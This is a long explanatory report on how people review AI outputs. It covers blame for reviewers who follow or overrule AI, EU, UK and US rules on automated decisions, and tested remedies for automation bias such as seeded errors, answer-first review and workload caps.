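Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 American participants to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Most of the percentages below come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology. The one-third figure comes from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

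| Share who held the radiologist liable | The AI had flagged the problem | The AI had missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Brain bleed, when participants learned the AI's error rate | 48.8% | About one-third |

The radiologist missed the brain bleed in every version. The share of people who blamed the radiologist for this was 23 percentage points higher when the radiologist had overruled a correct warning from the AI than when the AI had missed the bleed too.

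A radiologist who knew these figures would have a reason to order more tests whenever the AI flagged something, even if they thought the alarm was false. That would catch some bleeds and send some healthy people for needless scans. The experiment didn't measure blame for a needless scan, but few patients are likely to sue over one.

Telling participants about the AI's error rate reduced blame in both situations. Those who read the version where the AI had flagged the bleed learned that half of its alarms were false, which makes dismissing one look more sensible. A hospital that measures and records its AI's error rate could therefore make it safer for staff to disagree with the AI.

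The order of work also matters. The team's next experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk*, had 282 participants and, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, used the same hypothetical case. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The patient's outcome was the same in both versions.

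So a procedure can protect a reviewer from blame without catching the error. Bernstein told the managed-care journal AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice will also lengthen reading time, and that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower liability. An examiner with under five minutes per claim can't choose to spend extra time unless the insurer changes the quota.

### Blame for reasonable trust

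An AI that is more accurate than its reviewer will still make some mistakes. If the reviewer follows it and it is wrong, the reviewer chose well and had bad luck.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) links a person's causal responsibility to how much weight they give a system's output. A claims examiner might demand strong evidence before paying a claim the AI has flagged, and accept weaker evidence for one it has passed. A wider gap between those standards gives the AI more influence over the outcome and the examiner less. A wide gap is sensible when the AI is very accurate, and an observer who judged by causal contribution would then assign the examiner little responsibility for the AI's errors.

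Observers may still blame people for mistakes they make with AI advice. The review *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* cites experiments in which people blamed judges more for a sentencing decision that proved mistaken if the judges had used AI advice than if they hadn't. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people rated their trust in a human adviser and an AI assistant. The adviser's performance mainly affected trust in the adviser, and trust didn't shift towards the AI even when it visibly caught and corrected errors. The researchers suggest that people keep holding the human responsible, though trust is an indirect measure of blame.

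Professionals expect to answer for decisions they make with AI. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a colleague who trusted the machine and whose patient then died by suicide: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts agree the professional remains responsible for the final decision. It adds that doctors may one day be negligent if they ignore an AI that has become part of standard care. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

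Using AI brought judges extra blame, while following its advice protected doctors, but the experiments made different comparisons. The judges could have worked without AI, whereas the doctors already had its advice and could only accept or reject it. The insurance examiner is in the doctors' position, because the employer has decided that there will be an AI draft.

The examiner also differs from both because most of the blame would come from a supervisor, since an injured claimant would normally sue the insurer. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* notes that judgments of responsibility can depend on a person's authority and opportunity to prevent the error. A tight quota reduces that opportunity, which is a reason to blame the insurer instead. The experiments on doctors didn't test this, because none of their scenarios mentioned a quota.

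### How a recommendation can lower the cost of a mistake

The study of Kentucky bail decisions, in which recommendations made judges more lenient, is also relevant to blame. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

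Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this change to separate two explanations. If a recommendation matters only because it informs judges about risk, judges who already knew the risk level should have made the same decisions as before. If it also shields them from blame, they should have become more lenient.

In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

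pC > dD

where p is the chance that a defendant released without it will miss court or be arrested again, C is the blame the judge expects if that happens, d is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, and D is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Let p be 20%, C 10, d 50% and D 3. The left side is 2 and the right side 1.5, so the judge requires money. If an official recommendation to release cuts the expected blame to 6, the left side falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant. The judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

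Albright examined about 131,000 cases. Roughly 90% were low or moderate risk, but before the law took effect, judges had released only 32% of defendants without requiring money. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants then rose by about 50%. New information may explain some of that rise, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases, and the 30–40% increase in borderline cases takes the other 20% into account. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with only minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could recognise as low-risk without an algorithm.

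This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. It is weaker evidence that blame was the reason, because Albright inferred the lower cost of error from judges' behaviour rather than measuring it. The judges may have thought the law showed what legislators considered right. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright writes more cautiously that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions".

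If blame was the reason, it could also make reviewers harsher. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. An AI that recommends refusing an insurance claim might likewise protect the examiner from blame for refusing it and expose them to blame for approving it.

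### The human in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Exceptions include decisions the person has consented to and decisions necessary for a contract. In both cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

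A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve the system's output. The EU's Court of Justice made a related tactic harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use, argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

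In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, mainly for breaching Article 22 by automatically suspending or permanently removing drivers between 2018 and 2022 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber has appealed. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The case was relatively simple because the authority found that no human had made the decisions. It doesn't settle how much a reviewer must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

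Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

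These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Pannini and Benassi report that the oversight requirement for software that manages workers now starts in December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims handling, so the Act may not protect someone in the insurance examiner's job.

Knowing about automation bias would also do little to help examiners who skip checks because of a quota, since they may already know that the AI makes mistakes. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation.

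### Protection for people who overrule the system

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive comes closest to addressing the reviewer's incentives. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must also have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions, and those staff must have the authority to override them.

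The article protects overseers from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions. "Other adverse treatment" is broad enough to support a claim over a poor appraisal or a lost bonus, although courts would have to decide how far it extends.

The protection applies only to people whom a platform has put in charge of overseeing and evaluating automated decisions, so an insurance examiner or a call-centre manager can't claim it. Even within a platform, it may not cover everyone who deals with those decisions. Article 11 requires platforms to name contact people who can explain a decision to the worker it affects. They too must have competence, training and authority, but the article doesn't repeat the protection from dismissal. An employee who approves suspensions all day might have to show that this counts as oversight in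 order to be protected.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published the day before the deadline, counted only three countries that had written it into law, and reported that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft.

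On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules swiftly and fully, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported. The delay matters to overseers because a directive generally binds private employers only through national law. If a platform in Berlin dismisses an overseer for overriding its software, the overseer can't normally rely on Article 10 alone. The count of four countries concerns the directive as a whole, so it doesn't establish that each of them protects overseers equally strongly.

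### Rules in Britain and the United States

Britain has no law specific to AI, but its data-protection law covers automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". People affected by significant decisions of this kind can ask for human intervention. An employer's token approval doesn't count as meaningful involvement under this wording, but the Act doesn't specify how long a meaningful review takes.

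Spatola lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the U.S. states developing rules for government AI that include human review. Spatola warns that productivity targets and lack of time can lead reviewers to accept AI output routinely.

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Under federal guidance from 2024, Medicare Advantage plans may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

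Both rules concern the basis of a denial. An insurer could comply on paper by giving a doctor the patient's file and 90 seconds to read it. A patient could cite such a short review as evidence that the doctor hadn't really considered the file, but would need the insurer's records to prove it. In the UnitedHealth litigation, the plaintiffs won access to records of staff incentives through breach-of-contract claims, without relying on a rule about AI oversight.

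### Do the rules reach quotas and targets?

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or bans quotas for reviewers, but several could make a quota or an adherence target risky for the employer.

| Rule | Quotas and time per case | Adherence targets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No limit, but a very short review may not count as a human decision | No ban, but a target could suggest that decisions draw strongly on the AI |
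| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for managing workers | No limit, but overseers need "necessary support", which could include time | No ban, but overseers must be able to disregard the output |
| Platform Work Directive | Platforms need "sufficient human resources" for oversight | Platforms may not punish overseers for doing their job |
| UK data-protection law | No limit, but human involvement must be meaningful | No ban, but a strict target could make involvement less meaningful |
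| California's law on health insurers | No limit, but the reviewer must consider the patient's history | No ban, but the professional must make the decision |

The SCHUFA judgment concerned a lender's use of a score, so applying the GDPR to an adherence target is an inference, though a fairly direct one. A company that required staff to stay within 1% of an algorithm's predictions would struggle to argue that the predictions played only a small part in the decisions. However, the GDPR gives rights to the person affected by the decision, so a reviewer harmed by the target would have to rely on other law.

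The Platform Work Directive also forbids platforms to use automated monitoring in ways that put "undue pressure" on platform workers. This could limit throughput targets, but it mainly protects drivers, couriers and others who get their jobs through a platform. Someone a platform employs to check AI output as an online task might qualify, but an overseer on its office staff would not.

Overseers have better protection against adherence targets than against quotas. If a platform expects an overseer to reverse no more than 5% of automated suspensions, and dismisses one who reversed 12% after reading the files, it punishes the overseer for using the authority that the directive requires them to have. If the platform instead dismisses the overseer for reviewing 60 cases a day when the quota was 100, it can cite low output. The overseer would have to argue that reading the files was part of the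 job and that the platform had too few staff to do it properly.

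## What gets reviewers to disagree when they should?

Legal protection may allow a reviewer to reject an AI's output, but it doesn't help them identify which outputs to reject. The insurer could raise its override rate by telling examiners to reverse one draft in ten, but its decisions would get worse. A useful remedy makes examiners override more of the incorrect drafts without overriding more of the correct ones.

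### Warnings and lessons

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tried this in the experiment that compared students flying alone with pairs. Some crews were told they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others were told they had to. A third group was told they had to check and was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

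Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt made a detectable difference, and having a second crew member didn't help. But crews who heard an explanation of the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for crews told only that they could check. The explanation didn't reduce omission errors, possibly because a directive gives people a moment at which to check, whereas silence doesn't. A similar briefing might get the insurance examiner to open the file before approving a refusal, but not to look for a forged invoice that the AI hadn't flagged.

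Lessons about AI's weaknesses can also make people reject good answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 19 Estonian school students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, while another 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

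Students who read the full text accepted slightly fewer wrong recommendations, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected nearly twice as many right recommendations. Across both groups, students rejected wrong recommendations 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. The experiment had only 36 students, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance.

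Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop where they discussed faulty chatbot answers and practised improving their questions to a chatbot. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot and could use a suggested question for each problem. Half of the suggestions left out important information.

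| Lesson | Bad suggestions accepted, without and with the lesson | Good suggestions rejected, without and with the lesson | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's explanation of the errors | 64%, 43% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Puppart and Aru's text | 55.9%, 48.7% (not significant) | 19.1%, 36.8% | 3.4 minutes |
| Clerc and colleagues' workshop | 66.7%, 51.5% | 20.8%, 25.6% (not significant) | 2 hours |

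The workshop comes closest to the pattern an employer would want. However, the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. They also found no significant difference between the workshop's effects on bad and good suggestions, so it may have made pupils slightly more sceptical of everything. If the effect lasts, two hours is a short time to spend, since adding half a minute to each of an examiner's 100 daily claims would take longer than that within three days.

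General warnings to distrust AI look less promising. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. According to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the project, urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

A warning can also make people check more without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers planted three wrong ratings for each job. Some participants read a warning that such systems make errors. Others read that the law made them responsible for verifying the ratings, and that they would have to explain their choices.

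The responsibility notice made people feel more responsible, but they didn't check more or choose better. Those who read the error warning opened about 15 detailed pages for the first job, compared with 8 for people who read neither notice. For the second job, the only clear increase was in reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where the planted errors weren't visible. They didn't choose better applicants for either job, but they rated their own decisions more highly. All three groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room to improve. An insurer that issued such a warning might still find that its examiners click more and feel more confident without making better decisions.

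### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Paying people for accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong. Participants who used the AI were 9% accurate, or 16% when paid for accuracy, while those without it were 27% accurate. That gap is a reason to change when reviewers see the AI's output, as well as what they earn for checking it.

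One option is the answer-first procedure that most reliance experiments use. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which procedures like this, which interrupt automatic acceptance, reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence and three such procedures did not reduce bias, particularly among participants less inclined towards effortful thinking.

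People who answer before seeing the AI's answer must still decide whether to switch, and both the physicians who used a language model and the Upwork workers often chose wrongly. A recorded first answer shows when a person and the AI disagree, but not which is right.

An employer could take that decision away from the first reviewer by using a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this procedure with giving people AI advice and concludes that combining independent answers improves accuracy. The second person is more likely to help here than in Skitka's crews, where both students watched the same aid on the same screen.

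Independent review takes much more time, though. Suppose the insurer's AI is right on 98% of claims, an examiner working without it is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 claims, they disagree on 116. The second examiner gets about 12 of those wrong, and the first examiner and the AI make the same mistake on another two. That leaves 14 errors, compared with 20 for the AI alone. If a claim takes 15 minutes from scratch, the procedure takes about 280 hours to remove six errors, while reviewing the AI's drafts at the current pace takes 80 hours.

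The insurer could reserve the procedure for a random sample of claims. An examiner who judged ten claims a day from scratch would spend two and a half hours on them, leaving 3.7 minutes for each of the other 90 instead of 4.8. The insurer could also use the sample to measure how often the AI and the examiners disagree when neither has influenced the other.

### Required reasons

One approach lets reviewers see the AI's output from the start but requires them to answer a question about it before they approve it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people on writing tasks such as a report on a set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging whether the work was ready, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would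 change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it didn't increase the mental effort of the task. Combining it with the exercise about changing a step may have been no better than using one exercise alone, or even worse. Participants found the exercise about changing a step more helpful, so staff who were allowed to choose might pick the less effective one. The drop in over-reliance is encouraging, but looking for assumptions could also make people doubt good plans.

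For the insurer, a comparable question might be "Which document would make this refusal wrong?" To answer, an examiner would have to think of a document, such as a receipt, and would then have a reason to look for it. At 30 seconds a draft, the question would take 50 minutes of a shift, or ten if the insurer asked it only about refusals and a fifth of the drafts were refusals. Examiners should have to answer it both when they approve a draft and when they reverse one, so that approving isn't the easier choice. After a few hundred claims, examiners might start pasting in a stock answer, and a short experiment can't measure that risk.

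### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Examiners would have more time for each draft if they had fewer drafts to review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a rule for deciding which AI answers an organisation can release unread. One AI system writes an answer and another scores it. Human experts grade a sample of the results, and their grades determine how high the score must be before an answer is released. The rule limits the error rate among released answers, with a stated level of statistical confidence.

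In a test on questions about financial documents, Cho and Sun released some answers unread. The share released this way rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts graded more answers, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. At the same rates, the insurer could release 24 of an examiner's 100 drafts unread, leaving 6.3 minutes for each of the other 76. Experts would have to grade a sample first, and no examiner would catch the errors in the released drafts, which would be about three in every 1,000 drafts overall.

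An AI can also pass a case to a person by withholding its prediction, but people may misread that. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged three patient cases alone and six with AI. For a randomly chosen group, the AI withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong and stated that it was doing so. This reduced the overall harm from wrong predictions, but clinicians missed more of the conditions patients had. Perhaps they treated the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, as some of the mammogram readers may have done. An insurer that withheld the AI's predictions on claims it was likely to get wrong might likewise prevent some wrongful refusals but miss more fraud.

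A person could also review only the uncertain parts of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divided the assessment of academic papers into ten aspects. Its rule chose aspects that mattered for the result and on which the AI's assessment left the most doubt about what a human would think. Across up to 3,408 conference submissions, predictions based on human judgments of three aspects matched those based on all ten.

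Judging only three aspects could save a lot of reading, but the researchers took the human judgments from existing reviews, whose writers had assessed the whole paper. So the result doesn't establish that people would judge those aspects equally well if they looked at nothing else. An examiner asked only "Does the file contain a receipt?" would probably find the one on page nine, but might never notice a forged invoice on page four.

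### Seeded errors

Airports have long tested screeners by using software to insert an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, a message reveals that it was a test, and if not, a message points out the miss. Real bombs are so rare that the airport could not otherwise measure how well each screener looks for them.

An insurer could plant wrong drafts in much the same way:

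1. Take a settled claim on which the AI made a mistake that someone corrected, or put an error into a draft that was right.
2. Place it, unmarked, among the day's real drafts.
3. Tell examiners in advance how often seeded errors appear and how much they earn for catching one.
4. Record the examiner's decision, and stop it before any letter or payment goes out.
5. Tell the examiner the result and pay any bonus.

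Seeds, which are drafts with planted errors, raise the share of drafts that are wrong, so a check is more likely to pay off. If a check costs $0.20 and finds 60% of errors, the reward per caught error required by the checking formula is $16.67 when 2% of drafts are wrong and $3.33 when 10% are. Raising the share from 2% to 10% takes about eight seeds in every 100 drafts.

The insurer can't simply pay $3.33 for every caught error, because it doesn't know which of its real drafts are wrong. Yin and colleagues' scheme therefore pays a bonus only for seeds. If ρ is the share of drafts that are seeds, c the cost of a check and q its chance of finding an error, the bonus must be at least

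c/(ρq)

With eight seeded errors in every 100 drafts, the bonus comes to $4.17 for each one caught. An examiner would catch about five a day and earn $20. A bonus for every correct decision would have to total about $1,650 a day to motivate the same checks. The bonus for catching seeded errors doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate, so its cost stays the same as the AI improves.

Using more seeds wouldn't reduce the total bonus, because doubling their share would halve the payment for each one while the examiner caught twice as many. It would also take up more of the shift. Eight seeds at 4.8 minutes each take 38 minutes, or about $15 in wages. The bonus and these wages total $35 a day, and the examiner catches about 1.1 real errors.

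Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations using data from an election survey and a study of proteins. It reached a given statistical precision for roughly 80% less money than other methods with the survey data and 70% less with the protein data. But the simulated workers chose their effort exactly as the model assumes, knowing both the bonus and the share of seeds, so the simulations can't show how tired or resentful people would respond.

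#### False alarms

Like the checking formula, the model leaves out right outputs that checking makes wrong. If examiners can only approve or reverse a draft, they could collect every bonus by reversing everything. To prevent this, the insurer would also need drafts it knows are right and a deduction for reversing them. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and examiners catch 60% of them, they correct 12, so accuracy improves only if they reverse fewer than about 1.2% of the right drafts. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the limit is about 0.3%.

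Seeds could push examiners over those limits even if nobody is trying to game the scheme. An examiner might notice a missing date stamp, which is ten times as common on wrong drafts as on right ones. If 2% of drafts are wrong, the missing stamp raises the chance of an error to 17%, so the examiner should probably approve. If seeds raise the share of wrong drafts to 10%, the missing stamp raises the chance to 53%, and the same examiner has reason to reverse the draft. For a real claim, the 17% estimate is the better one, but the examiner can't tell which claims are real. The insurer could reduce this problem by asking examiners to pass doubtful drafts to a colleague who sees no seeds, though this would take up the colleague's time.

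#### Gaming and trust

Examiners might learn to recognise seeds and check nothing else. Altered drafts are easy to produce, but their errors may not look like ones the AI would make. Past mistakes are genuine, but the insurer has a limited supply of them. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds, and argue that examiners should generally have to check the output to identify a seed. Seeds therefore need careful preparation, because an old claim number or a superseded policy clause would give one away without any checking. One examiner could also warn the others.

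Workers may also see seeds as traps. Yin and colleagues' scheme requires an employer to announce the share of seeds and the bonus, and they call for fair wages, transparent rules and respect for workers' autonomy. Dismissing people for missing seeds would give examiners a strong reason to share tips on recognising them, and would encourage examiners to reverse any draft that looked slightly odd.

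### Workload limits and appraisal

Caps on workload, credit for justified overrides and targets for depth of review have been recommended for AI review but not tested. The best evidence for giving reviewers more time comes from Newman and colleagues' survey of software developers. Among those who could compare, 56% said that reviewing code drained them more than before AI-assisted coding, while 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% said they had less patience and focus for it.

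Developers rated organisational support for review, including time and resources, among the most helpful strategies they had used. They also favoured moving work back to whoever wrote the code, and Newman and colleagues recommend that developers revise their code with an AI reviewer before asking a colleague to review it. The developers reported what seemed to help, but nobody measured whether they caught more errors.

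The law already limits how much work people in some jobs can do in a day. In the United States, federal rules let a laboratory worker examine at most 100 slides of cells by microscope in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. The insurance examiner's quota sets the same number as a minimum.

If the insurer capped the work at 60 claims a day, examiners would have eight minutes for each claim, and the insurer would need two-thirds more examiners to handle the same volume. A cap removes the pressure to hurry, but it doesn't give examiners a reason to spend the extra time checking. The insurer could test the cap by randomly assigning teams to 60 or 100 claims a day, planting the same errors in both groups' drafts, and counting how many wrong and right drafts each team reversed.

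#### Credit for overrides

An examiner who reverses a draft may spend 15 minutes writing a new decision, which uses up the time for three claims under the quota. Counting a justified override as three completed claims would remove that penalty. The insurer could also pay for justified overrides, but it would need to deduct something for mistaken ones. If an examiner gains G for a right override and loses D for a wrong one, overriding pays when the chance that the draft is wrong exceeds

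D/(G + D)

If the reward for a correct override equals the deduction for a wrong one, the examiner overrides when more than 50% sure that the draft is wrong. A $4 reward and a $1 deduction lower the threshold to 20%, which might suit refusals that could seriously harm a claimant. With no deduction, the threshold is zero, and the examiner has an incentive to reverse any draft that has a chance of being wrong.

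Someone also has to decide which overrides were justified. A colleague could review the file without knowing which decision came from the AI, and so would have no reason to favour it. If an examiner overrides three drafts a day, this would take the colleague about 45 minutes. In the closest test, Holstein and colleagues offered participants a bonus for images they solved themselves. The bonus changed participants' choices far more than their accuracy.

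#### Targets for depth

An employer could require reviewers to open a minimum number of pages or write a minimum number of comments, but this might not improve their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues found that people who opened more detailed pages chose more suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. However, when a warning led people to open more pages, they did not choose better applicants.

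The share of planted errors that an examiner catches is harder to inflate with clicks. At eight planted errors a day, an examiner would see about 160 in 20 shifts, enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within about eight percentage points. The insurer would need to report this rate alongside the share of correct drafts that the examiner reversed, because someone who reverses every draft would have a perfect catch rate. It would also need to keep varying the kinds of errors it plants, or examiners would learn to look for one kind, such as missing receipts, and overlook everything else.
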